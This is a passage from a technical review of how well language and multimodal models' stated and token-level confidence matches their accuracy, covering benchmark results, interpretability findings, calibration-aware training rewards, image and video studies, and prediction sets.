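| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.188 | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best Brier score. Gemini answered more questions correctly, which by itself improves the score, while Claude gained more from varying its confidence. The volunteer gained the most from varying confidence.

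Five models did worse than the random-guessing baseline of 0.1875, but the last column is a fairer comparison because it accounts for each model's accuracy. Four of the five scored close to their value in that column or slightly better, so their stated confidence was of little use but did little harm. Only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have done much better by stating 55% every time. Nearly all its stated values were close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, and they had little relation to whether the answer was right.

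Flash-Lite was one of the newest Google models in the test, so calibration doesn't always improve with each release. Size predicted calibration better, since the larger model of a generation always had the lower Brier score. More reasoning may also help. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort, but these differences are not much larger than the variation between runs.

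The models were sometimes underconfident. On the unknowable questions, the stronger models tended to state 25% confidence but were right far more often than that, and Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question.

This is a small test. One person wrote all the questions, one volunteer supplied the human baseline, and the categories were chosen to provoke errors. Developers have since released newer models but rarely publish calibration figures.

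### Small open models

Small open models can do far worse. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) compared stated and token confidence in five instruction-tuned models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using the same questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. Token confidence was calculated from the probabilities of the option letters alone. Stated confidence was the decimal between 0 and 1 that the model gave when asked in a follow-up message.

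| Model | Accuracy | ECE, token probability | ECE, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 15.7% | 0.497 | 0.783 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25.9% | 0.315 | 0.673 |
| Phi-4-mini | 29.4% | 0.192 | 0.608 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.7% | 0.085 | 0.625 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.5% | 0.125 | 0.707 |

Stated confidence was on average 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy. For Gemma, which got about one question in six right, that means an average stated confidence of roughly 94%. All five models were still heavily overconfident when asked for a percentage instead of a decimal.

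The accuracies may be too low because the scoring rule accepted an answer only if the reply, or its last line, began with the correct letter. On another benchmark, the same rule marked most answers wrong when the model reasoned step by step first. Such an error would raise the ECE in both columns, so it is unlikely to explain the difference between them.

In individual tests on four easier benchmarks, the ECE of stated confidence ranged from 0.32 lower to 0.30 higher than that of token probability. The worst failures came on hard questions, where the token probabilities were spread over several answer letters but stated confidence stayed high.

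Models sometimes fail to state a confidence that can be evaluated. With one prompt wording, Mistral-7B gave a readable confidence for only 0.2% of the examples in one dataset, although it usually gave one with the other wordings.

Overconfidence does more harm when stated confidence also fails to separate right answers from wrong ones. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) tested Gemma 3 4B on 1,000 trivia questions. The model stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of them and got 57.2% right. The AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.554, barely better than chance.

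### The same few values

Larger models also tend to state the same few confidence values. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé had Qwen3-32B label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative and state its confidence. It used only eight confidence values across the whole dataset, and gave exactly 95% for more than half of its answers. Across four classification datasets, the five most common values made up an average of 92% of the confidences it stated. Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved the same way.

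Stated confidence takes so few values that many answers tie, which leaves a user few cut-offs to choose from. On the film reviews, discarding the least confident 23.6% of answers left an accuracy of 97.9%. To get past 98%, the user had to discard 39.7%, because there was no cut-off in between. Stated likelihoods cause the same kind of ties when used as scores for prediction sets.

Where token probabilities are available, they can break ties between answers with the same stated confidence. The model assigns a probability to every possible digit in each place of a score such as "95". Merdjanovska and colleagues averaged over those digits and obtained at least 630 distinct values per dataset instead of 8 to 12. Discarding 28.1% of the film-review answers was then enough to pass 98%. But ECE barely changed, from 0.235 to 0.234 on average, so the clustering makes confidence coarse but is not the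 main reason it is wrong.

### Imitation of human phrasing

Seven of Qwen's eight values were multiples of five, which people also prefer. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on how people express doubt. Speakers round to multiples of five when they don't know the exact value or don't need it. They hedge out of politeness, especially towards someone of higher status, and they may exaggerate their certainty to persuade. Words are even vaguer than numbers, since people use "possible" for probabilities from 17% to 89%. A model trained to continue such text learns when people write "95%", which depends on much more than how often they are right.

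Imitation of people plausibly explains why models state their confidence in round numbers. It is a less convincing explanation for why those numbers are high, because the evidence is mostly that human and model habits look similar, and models don't copy human hedging very faithfully. Ulmer and colleagues cite a 2025 test by the *Columbia Journalism Review* in which ChatGPT misidentified news articles 67% of the time but used phrases such as "it's possible" in only 7.5% of its replies.

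Post-training seems to raise stated confidence further. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026), the base version of Llama-3.1-8B stated an average confidence between 19% and 52%, depending on the dataset and experiment, while the instruction-tuned version stated 88%. Both versions learned from the same human writing in pretraining, so imitation of that writing cannot explain the difference.

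### Components that raise the number

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, searched instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B for the parts that produce high stated confidence. Each model answered a factual question and, in a second turn, stated its confidence from 0 to 99. The researchers took the model's logits just before it wrote the number, and subtracted the average for low values such as 10 and 25 from the average for high values such as 80 and 90. The larger this gap, the more strongly the model favoured a high number.

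They then copied each conversation in which the model had answered wrongly, replacing the wrong answer with the right one. They used the cases where this swap sharply reduced the gap to estimate how much each internal connection contributed to it. The connections that mattered led mostly to components in the middle and late layers. In Qwen, nearly all of these components were MLP blocks, which process each position in the text separately. Llama also relied on two attention heads, which move information between positions. Removing the 3,000 strongest connections, fewer than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of the gap.

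To test whether these components also affect the numbers that a model writes, Zhao and colleagues changed the output of the top ten while the model stated its confidence. They subtracted the average difference between the original and swapped conversations, multiplied by an adjustable strength. At the best strength they tried, ECE on PopQA, a set of questions about people and things of varying fame, fell from 0.492 to 0.111 for Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.020 for Llama. ECE on MMLU fell less, from 0.281 to 0.188 for Qwen and from 0.171 to 0.074 for Llama. The intervention also worked on the larger Qwen2.5-7B.

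When Zhao and colleagues raised the intervention's strength from 0.5 to 0.6 for Llama on PopQA, ECE fell from 0.063 to 0.020 but the Brier score rose from 0.146 to 0.161. The answers had not changed, so the stronger intervention probably reduced discrimination by making confidence more uniform across right and wrong answers. Platt scaling, a simpler method that fits a curve from stated to corrected confidence on labelled questions, reached a lower ECE than the intervention in all four comparisons. The intervention is therefore more useful as evidence that the components it targets cause part of the overconfidence than as a way to correct it.

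A model's stated confidence does not seem to depend on whether the answer is right. Asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, Qwen answered "architect". Zhao and colleagues replaced that answer with the true one, "politician", then with a plausible wrong one, "priest", and an unrelated one, "board game". Across all the selected cases, the gap between high and low confidence shrank by 8.50 with the true answer, 7.71 with the plausible wrong answer and 8.68 with the unrelated one. The model leaned towards high confidence in its own answer, and less so in any replacement. Because the researchers had selected cases in which the true answer lowered confidence, the experiment doesn't show how common this pattern is.

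### An accuracy signal that does not reach the number

Other features of a model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next, do carry information about correctness. Miao and Ungar recorded activations at the end of a prompt that asked for an answer and did not mention confidence. They fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations, to predict how often the model would answer correctly in 50 attempts. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output correlated with accuracy at 0.80. A second probe, fitted on a prompt that asked only for confidence, predicted the number the model would state.

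The weights of each probe define a direction in the space of activations. Cosine similarity is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles. For these two probes, it stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also almost at right angles, so the two signals are about as unrelated as they would be by chance. Miao and Ungar confirmed this with ten directions for each signal. The average angle between the two groups was 76 to 80 degrees, compared with 79 degrees for random groups.

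The relation changed when one prompt asked for both a confidence figure and a solution. The directions for high confidence and high accuracy, now measured as differences between group averages, became opposed, with a similarity as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination". But the prompt asked for the number before the solution, and they generally recorded activations before the model had written anything. In those cases, the text of the reasoning can't be the cause, though the request for a solution may matter.

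Pushing the activations along the confidence direction changed the model's stated confidence. For Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, a set of competition problems, average stated confidence went from 18% at the strongest negative push to 86% at the strongest positive one. Miao and Ungar then used the first probe to estimate the chance of success on each question, and chose the push that would bring stated confidence to that value. On MATH, ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral-7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen2.5-7B.

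These figures are not directly comparable with those from the other studies. The model rated each problem without solving it, so the rating was a forecast of its performance on the question rather than its confidence in a particular answer. The final confidence was an average over 50 samples, and the probe needed questions with known answers.

Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has the information but fails to express it. The successful repair supports this, although a probe can also detect features that correlate with difficulty, such as a problem's topic or length, even if the model doesn't use them to assess its own answers. Cacioli found a similar gap in Gemma 3 4B, where linear probes reached an AUROC of up to 0.837 on trivia questions, compared with 0.554 for stated confidence on the same questions.

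Fine-tuning can make the stated confidence reflect some of that information. Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 questions and trained the model to state a confidence based on how many were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The preregistered first attempt left out questions that the model usually got wrong, so almost every training example had a target near 95%, and AUROC fell to 0.509. A second attempt, which was not preregistered, included the hard questions and raised AUROC to 0.774, but the model stated either 5% or 95% almost every time. Answers at 95% were right 77.1% of the time and answers at 5% were right 22.3%, so both levels were off by 17 to 18 points. The model's accuracy on trivia also dropped, from 57.2% to 49.7%.

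### Rewards that leave confidence out

Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer stated at 99% confidence earns the same 0 as a wrong answer stated at 10%, or as "I don't know", so nothing in the reward favours stating confidence accurately. The reward also encourages guessing, because an answer with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average and abstaining earns nothing.

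Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add the Brier score to the reward. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

A wrong answer now earns −0.98 at 99% confidence and −0.01 at 10%. For an answer with a true chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p - \left[(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)\right] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

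The second term is zero when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right, leaving $p^2$. This is largest for the answer most likely to be right, so the model can't gain by giving a bad answer and stating low confidence in it.

That last property depends on the choice of score. The logarithmic score, like the Brier score, is a proper scoring rule, meaning that it favours reporting the true chance, but its penalties have no limit. Under the logarithmic score, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated at 50%, would earn $0.5 + \ln 0.5 \approx -0.19$ on average, less than the 0 earned by an absurd answer stated at 0%.

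Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often lack the evidence it needed. They also tested the trained models on six other datasets.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, other datasets |
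|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

The right-or-wrong reward lowered ECE on HotpotQA because accuracy rose towards the confidence the model already stated. But with an AUROC of 0.50, its confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and its calibration got worse on the other datasets. The Brier term nearly eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by about one point. On the other datasets, it halved the base model's calibration error to 0.21, which is still large. In a separate experiment on maths, it reduced ECE from 0.26 to 0.10.

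Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that combining accuracy and calibration in one reward makes them compete during training. Suppose a model is overconfident on a question, but its confident attempts are right more often than its hesitant ones. Training can lower the average confidence by making confident attempts rarer, which also makes right answers rarer. They prove that, under these conditions, the update that improves calibration partly opposes the one that improves accuracy. Their calculation treats accuracy as a fixed target, although higher accuracy would also narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy. The result is compatible with the theorem behind the Brier reward, which describes the best possible outcome of training, not the steps towards it.

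Their method rewards the reasoning and answer tokens only for correctness, and the confidence tokens for being close to a target. The target combines the result of that attempt with the share of eight attempts at the same question that were right. Across five maths benchmarks, this reduced the average ECE of Qwen3-8B from 0.435 to 0.128, with an average accuracy of 60.8%. With the combined reward of Damani and colleagues, the same model reached an ECE of 0.139 and an accuracy of 56.5%.

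So the main advantage of separate rewards is in accuracy, and its size depends on the baseline. Ordinary right-or-wrong training gave 60.4% accuracy when Ma and colleagues took confidence from token probabilities, but 57.4% when the model had to state its confidence. Accuracy with the combined reward was less than one point below the second figure. The drop was larger in programming, where accuracy on one version of LiveCodeBench was 32.0% with ordinary training, 26.7% with the combined reward and 31.4% with separate rewards.

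### Stated confidence against token probabilities

An influential early study, *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023), found that models' stated confidence was usually better calibrated than what the paper calls their conditional probabilities. It tested ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Llama-2-70B-Chat, all trained on human preferences, on three sets of short factual questions. For GPT-4 on TriviaQA, ECE was 0.024 for stated confidence and 0.078 for the conditional probabilities. Asking for several guesses, each with its own probability, often improved calibration further. On science questions, ChatGPT's ECE was 0.234 when it gave one guess and 0.065 when it gave four.

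As the alternative, Tian and colleagues used answer frequency over ten samples, because token probabilities were unavailable for most of the models. Later studies read the token probabilities directly, and their results conflict.

| Study | Models and task | ECE, stated | ECE, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karmakar and Chatterjee | Five small models, MMLU-Pro | 0.61 to 0.78 | 0.09 to 0.50 |
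| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, maths | 0.435 | 0.311 |
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B after right-or-wrong training, HotpotQA | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Merdjanovska and colleagues | Qwen3-32B, classification | 0.235 | 0.283 |
| Miao and Ungar | Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, MATH | 0.15 to 0.36 | 0.68 to 0.75 |

The studies conflict partly because they measured different token probabilities. Karmakar and Chatterjee used the probability of the first token of the reply, before any reasoning. Miao and Ungar had the model solve problems step by step and used the probability of its final answer, which is close to 1 once the reasoning has mentioned that answer. The studies also tested different models. Tian and colleagues mostly tested the large commercial systems of their day, and in the 2026 test of commercial models, larger models also had better stated confidence. The finding by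 Tian and colleagues may well hold for such systems on short factual questions, but it does not extend to small models on hard questions.

An answer's token probability and the model's stated confidence can also have nearly the same calibration error but differ greatly in discrimination. In the model that Damani and colleagues trained with right-or-wrong rewards, the two had almost identical ECE, but AUROC was 0.72 for token probability and 0.50 for stated confidence. Ma and colleagues found a similar difference in Qwen3-8B, 0.796 against 0.609. On the classification tasks of Merdjanovska and colleagues, stated confidence scored slightly higher than token probability, 0.661 against 0.623.

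## What changes when the question includes an image or a video?

A multimodal model adds a vision encoder, which converts an image into a list of vectors that the language model reads alongside the tokens of the question. For a video, the encoder typically processes a sample of still frames. Token probabilities, stated confidence and answer frequency are therefore available in the same form as for text-only questions. They can be miscalibrated for the same reasons, but the image also introduces new sources of error.

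Suppose a question shows a right-angled triangle with short sides labelled 6 and 8, and asks for the longest side, which is 10. A model might misread the 8 as a 3 and correctly calculate 6.7. It might read both labels correctly but reason badly, such as by adding them to get 14. Or it might make little use of the picture and answer 5, because many textbook triangles have sides of 3, 4 and 5. Researchers call this reliance on language priors. Bad reasoning also occurs in text-only models. Misreading or neglecting the image is specific to multimodal models, and their confidence seems to reflect these two errors poorly.

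### The same content as text and as an image

*Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested models on IsoBench, which presents the same problem both as an image and as text. A mathematical function, for example, appears either as a plotted curve or as an equation. The models reasoned step by step and then stated their confidence as a percentage.

| Model | ECE, all problems, image | ECE, all problems, text | ECE, maths, image | ECE, maths, text |
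|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.037 | 0.081 | 0.088 | 0.075 |
| o4-mini | 0.110 | 0.058 | 0.054 | 0.025 |
| o1 | 0.265 | 0.109 | 0.187 | 0.007 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.216 | 0.131 | 0.111 | 0.007 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.431 | 0.200 | 0.353 | 0.008 |
| InternVL3-78B | 0.412 | 0.198 | 0.339 | 0.007 |

Qwen2.5-VL-72B got 60.3% of the maths problems right when they were presented as images. If its ECE of 0.353 was all overconfidence, its average stated confidence was about 96%. The equations were easy for the models, so confidence that high was accurate there. Like text models, these models state high confidence almost regardless of the question. The problem specific to images is that they fail more often on content they can handle as text, and their confidence doesn't fall to match.

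OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were much better calibrated than most models, though on MathVista o4-mini's ECE was 0.388, not far below the small Qwen2.5-VL-7B's 0.418. Xuan and colleagues attribute the two models' better calibration to their ability to use images within their reasoning. The evidence for this explanation is thin because it rests on two models from one company, and both were also newer than o1 and differed from it in undisclosed ways.

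Accuracy and calibration also got worse when the models had to read the whole question from an image, even for o3 and o4-mini.

### Damaging the image

A multimodal model's confidence may barely change as an image gets worse, even though the model has less visual evidence to answer from. In *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) added increasing noise to the parts of images that held the key evidence. Accuracy fell sharply, while average confidence stayed almost level. A prediction set built from this confidence would be about as small for a noisy image as for a clear one.

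However, they measure confidence by how strongly the model favours its most likely tokens, averaged over every token in the reply, rather than by the probability of the answer. Many tokens in a reply are easy to predict whatever the image shows, so the average could hide a drop in confidence at the few tokens that depend on the image.

Du and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on pairs of clean and noisy images. The reward was larger when confidence differed more between the two images, and also favoured high confidence in right answers and low confidence in wrong ones. They tested the model on MathVision, a set of maths problems with diagrams, after damaging the images in four ways. Before training, damaging the images changed the model's confidence by −0.32 to +0.11 on their scale, depending on the kind of damage. After training, damaging them lowered its confidence by 0.86 to 1.39.

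Training that made the model less confident about damaged images only lowered its ECE on undamaged ones from 0.646 to 0.622, leaving it badly overconfident about clear images. The same training raised accuracy on MathVision by about three points, which could account for the whole improvement in ECE.

A 2025 method trained stated confidence on damaged images directly. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Object-Level Verbalized Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language Models via Semantic Perturbation*, used separate vision models to find and outline the object that a question was about. They added noise to that object and left the background alone. For a target confidence of $c$ per cent, the number of noise steps was

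$$T_c = T_{\max}\left(1 - \frac{c}{100}\right)$$

rounded to a whole number, so 100% meant a clean object and 0% meant the maximum noise. The model learned to state the target confidence for each image, first by imitation and then through preference training that favoured $c$ over $100 - c$.

The tests used POPE, which has questions about whether an object is present in a picture, and AMBER, which also covers objects' attributes and the relations between objects. ECE fell for all four models on all five parts of the two benchmarks. The table shows two of those parts: POPE's adversarial questions, about absent objects that would fit the scene, and AMBER's questions about attributes.

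| Model | POPE adversarial, before | After | AMBER attributes, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | 0.548 | 0.441 | 0.473 | 0.416 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.477 | 0.395 | 0.469 | 0.395 |
| InternVL2 | 0.185 | 0.129 | 0.250 | 0.225 |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 0.379 | 0.240 | 0.395 | 0.288 |

The improvement was consistent, but both Qwen models ended with an ECE of around 0.4. On the attribute questions, Qwen-VL's Brier score fell from 0.473 to 0.278, which is still worse than the 0.25 it would get by stating 50% confidence every time.

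The position of the noise mattered, as noise spread over the whole image brought no improvement. The same training on undamaged images didn't help either. Stated confidence also came to agree better with token confidence. For Qwen2-VL on the adversarial questions, their rank correlation rose from 0.11 to 0.37.

The remaining error likely arises because the training targets measure how much noise an object has, which is only loosely related to the chance of a wrong answer. A dog may be easy to recognise under half the maximum noise, but the target would still be 50%.

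### Separate confidence in seeing and reasoning

A single confidence figure can't show whether a doubtful answer comes from a blurred label or a shaky calculation. Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, trained models to describe the image, reason about it, and state a confidence for each step. The confidence in the answer is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$\frac{2\,c_{\text{vis}}\,c_{\text{reas}}}{c_{\text{vis}} + c_{\text{reas}}}$$

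With 0.3 for vision and 0.9 for reasoning, this gives 0.45, while the ordinary average would be 0.6. If the answer needed both steps to succeed and they failed independently, its true chance of being right would be 0.27.

Training the visual confidence is difficult because nobody has labelled which descriptions are right. As a substitute for labels, Xiao and colleagues hid 80% of the image and measured how much the probabilities of the tokens in the description changed. If they barely changed, the description probably didn't depend much on the image. The target for visual confidence was high when hiding most of the image changed the probabilities a lot and the model's probabilities were concentrated on a few tokens.

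Across 13 benchmarks, this method reduced the average ECE of Qwen3-VL-4B from 0.421 to 0.098. The strongest earlier method, retrained under the same conditions, reached 0.167. Average accuracy also rose, from 51.6% to 72.7%, so part of the fall in ECE came from accuracy rising toward the model's confidence. But AUROC also rose, from 0.524 to 0.763, which means the model's confidence became better at separating correct answers from wrong ones.

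Even so, the model may not base its confidence on its own description. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) swapped in a different description and compared the probabilities that the model gave to each possible confidence score before and after. The probabilities hardly changed in about 40% of cases for the original Qwen3-VL-4B, and in 82% to 90% for the version trained with VL-Calibration.

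In another test, all of each model's own description and reasoning was hidden just before it stated its confidence. Average confidence fell by 4.3 points in the original model and rose by 1.2 points in the trained one. The trained model used phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck" in 57% of its replies, but its confidence didn't systematically fall after them.

In another test, Yang and colleagues planted a single error in the description, the reasoning or the answer. Errors in the description had the least effect on confidence, but the model's confidence in its answer didn't need to fall, because the answer was still right and the model could still see the image. Replacing the right answer with a wrong one is a fairer test. This had more effect in the 8B models, but averaged over all three kinds of error, confidence fell by only 5 to 8 points across the two model sizes and both versions.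 Earlier work had found that confidence was similarly insensitive to the answer in text-only models.

Yang and colleagues suggest that a model can reach a low ECE by learning how often it succeeds on questions of a given difficulty. This would also explain much of the improvement in AUROC. Learning these success rates would not help when the model misreads the image in an easy question.

Prompting can separate the two steps with less work. Xuan and colleagues asked the model to describe the image and state its confidence in the description, then, in a second turn, to answer the question and state its confidence in the answer. On the image version of IsoBench, this lowered the ECE of Qwen2.5-VL-72B from 0.431 to 0.365. Accuracy also rose from 53.7% to 57.0%, which matches about half of the drop in ECE.

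### Medical images

The most thorough study of a single field is *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* by Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026). They tested eight open models, with 2 billion to 38 billion parameters, on three sets of questions about medical images (VQA-RAD, SLAKE and VQA-Med-2019). Some questions are closed, such as whether a scan is abnormal, and others are open-ended, such as which organ it shows. They measured confidence mainly by how often an answer appeared in 20 samples.

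| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 56.2% | 86.0% | 29.8 points | 0.316 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 60.5% | 94.3% | 33.8 points | 0.340 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.1% | 95.4% | 30.4 points | 0.307 |
| InternVL3-2B | 55.4% | 77.4% | 22.0 points | 0.227 |
| InternVL3-8B | 61.8% | 81.1% | 19.2 points | 0.204 |
| InternVL3-38B | 54.9% | 76.7% | 21.8 points | 0.231 |
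| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 43.4% | 64.0% | 20.6 points | 0.213 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 47.2% | 75.1% | 27.9 points | 0.285 |

Every model was overconfident, more so on open questions than on closed ones. Larger models were not consistently better calibrated. Byun and colleagues compared each model with the next size up in its family, on closed questions, open questions and both together. The larger model was better calibrated in 8 of the 15 comparisons and worse in 7. Larger models did better in the test of 15 commercial models, but that test used the models' stated confidence and the Brier score, which depends on accuracy as well as calibration.

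Changing the prompt didn't solve the problem either. Step-by-step reasoning helped little or not at all, and most ways of asking the model to state its confidence did no better than a plain request. The exception was asking for several guesses with a confidence for each, but this still left an ECE of 0.356 on open questions. The same method had also helped in the early text study by Tian and colleagues.

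Correcting the stated confidence afterwards worked far better. Platt scaling lowered its ECE from 0.243 to 0.038 on closed questions and from 0.419 to 0.042 on open ones, averaged over the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The remaining error was about 0.10 when each bin held the same number of answers, so these ECE values overstate the correction.

Platt scaling keeps answers in the same order of confidence, so it left AUROC unchanged. For stated confidence on closed questions, AUROC was only 0.52 to 0.60 in these models.

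All of this repeats what studies of text models have found. The part specific to images is a second signal, which Byun and colleagues added to improve the ranking. It comes from an existing method called VASE, which takes ten answers to the original image and ten to a slightly altered version that should not change the diagnosis. It groups the answers by meaning, contrasts the two sets, and gives a high score $h$ when the result suggests that the answer is not based on the image. A logistic regression then combines $h$ with the confidence $c$:

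$$\sigma(a\,c + b\,h + d)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $a$, $b$ and $d$ are fitted to labelled questions. In every fit, $b$ was zero or negative, so a higher VASE score never raised confidence. The table shows AUROC on open questions.

| Model | Answer frequency | With VASE | Stated confidence | With VASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.643 | 0.750 | 0.710 | 0.771 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.764 | 0.789 | 0.614 | 0.742 |
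| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 0.706 | 0.725 | 0.603 | 0.703 |

Some of the gain may come from the extra samples, since VASE also measures how much the answers vary. To check, Byun and colleagues replaced VASE with semantic entropy, which measures how much the answers' meanings vary without altering the image. AUROC was lower, so altering the image seems to help.

On closed questions, VASE was much less closely related to correctness, and its effect was inconsistent. The gap between the logits for "yes" and "no" worked better there, but it requires access to the logits. VASE needs 20 extra answers per question, although they are short and can be generated in parallel. About 100 to 200 labelled questions were enough to fit the combination.

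### Token probability against stated confidence

Multiple-choice questions about images allow a direct comparison of a model's token probabilities with its stated confidence. In *Instinct vs. Reflection*, Dang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) applied the softmax to the option letters and separately asked the model to state a probability for each option. They recorded both probabilities for the option with the highest token probability. The table shows their results on MMStar, a benchmark whose questions can't be answered reliably without the image.

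| Model | ECE, token | ECE, stated | AUROC, token | AUROC, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 0.171 | 0.269 | 0.707 | 0.547 |
| InternVL2.5-4B | 0.187 | 0.270 | 0.669 | 0.521 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.201 | 0.204 | 0.704 | 0.645 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.123 | 0.293 | 0.683 | 0.439 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 0.246 | 0.466 | 0.611 | 0.450 |
| GPT-4o | 0.284 | 0.217 | 0.740 | 0.590 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.437 | 0.191 | 0.658 | 0.619 |

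Token probability predicted errors better than stated confidence did in all seven models, including on two other general benchmarks, MMBench and ConBench. Stated confidence was better calibrated in the two OpenAI models on all three benchmarks. Both results fit the evidence from text models.

The ranking reversed on MMMU-Pro, a harder benchmark covering many academic subjects. For four of the open models, AUROC was 0.58 to 0.78 for stated confidence and 0.32 to 0.57 for token probability. This result may be unreliable, because the published figures imply that InternVL2.5-4B got about 54% of the questions right and the newer, larger InternVL3.5-8B only 29%.

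Two other extreme results are probably artefacts. GPT-4o's token probabilities had an ECE of 0.549 on AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams, but the figures imply an accuracy of about 21%, which is worse than guessing among four options. A fault in matching letters to options is more likely than a real failure of that size. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.376 on MMBench, which Dang and colleagues call severe overconfidence. But the model was right about 88% of the time, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.12 of the ECE. Most of the rest may come from their decision to record a missing confidence as 50%.

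Dang and colleagues then combined the signals in a logistic regression on token confidence, stated confidence, the agreement between them, the gap between the two most probable options, and how concentrated the option probabilities are. No weight can be negative, so a stronger signal never lowers the combined confidence. For InternVL3.5-8B on MMStar, ECE fell from 0.201 with the better single signal to 0.071 with the combination.

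The comparison is uneven because the combination was fitted to labelled answers, while the single signals were left uncorrected. Platt scaling of token confidence alone might have improved calibration about as much. AUROC is a better test of what combining adds. Across the five open models and GPT-4o on MMBench, MMStar and ConBench, combining the signals changed AUROC by between −4.5 and +4.4 points relative to the better single signal. So the combination improved calibration but did not reliably make errors easier to find.

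The stated confidence of newer commercial models can be well calibrated on general questions about images. GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an ECE of about 0.04 to 0.05 on MMBench. But when the task depends on fine visual detail, accuracy can fall as stated confidence rises. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), models judged whether images presented as legal evidence were real or synthetic. GPT-5.1 was right 65% of the time at confidence level 5 but only 29% at level 7, the top of the scale, which it chose far more often. Between the same two levels, accuracy fell from 66% to 21% for Qwen3-VL and from 72% to 55% for Gemini-3-Flash. Accuracy well below 50% on a two-way choice suggests a strong bias towards one verdict.

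### Video and audio

There is much less evidence on video. Xuan and colleagues gave models 32 frames from each video in VideoMMMU, a benchmark of educational videos with three tasks: picking out information, understanding it, and applying it to a new problem. GPT-4.1's accuracy on these tasks was 74.9%, 62.3% and 40.8%, and its ECE was 0.225, 0.342 and 0.549. If all of that error was overconfidence, its average stated confidence stayed at 96% to 97% while its accuracy fell by 34 points. The ECE of o3 was below 0.1 on all three tasks, even though it was hardly more accurate than GPT-4.1 on the last.

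This looks like the pattern for still images, but it doesn't show what effect video itself has, because the harder tasks also demand more reasoning. Xuan and colleagues did not compare each video with an equivalent text, test whether damaged or missing frames lowered confidence, or include questions about when something happens in a video. Experiments with TRON, a method that builds prediction sets from repeated samples, also use video, but they mainly concern the sets. None of the image studies above tested audio, so they don't show whether mishearing a word lowers a model's confidence any more than misreading a label does.

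## Does miscalibration break the coverage guarantee?

Some researchers give miscalibration as a reason to distrust prediction sets. In *Sample then Identify*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2024) give it as one of three reasons for developing TRON, which builds sets from repeated samples. They write that logits and stated confidence are often miscalibrated and that this leads to "biased prediction sets", but they cite no evidence for the claim and don't explain what "biased" means.

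Under split conformal prediction, miscalibration can't push average coverage, the share of sets that contain the right answer, below the target. It can make the sets larger than necessary, and it can make them cover some kinds of question much better than others.

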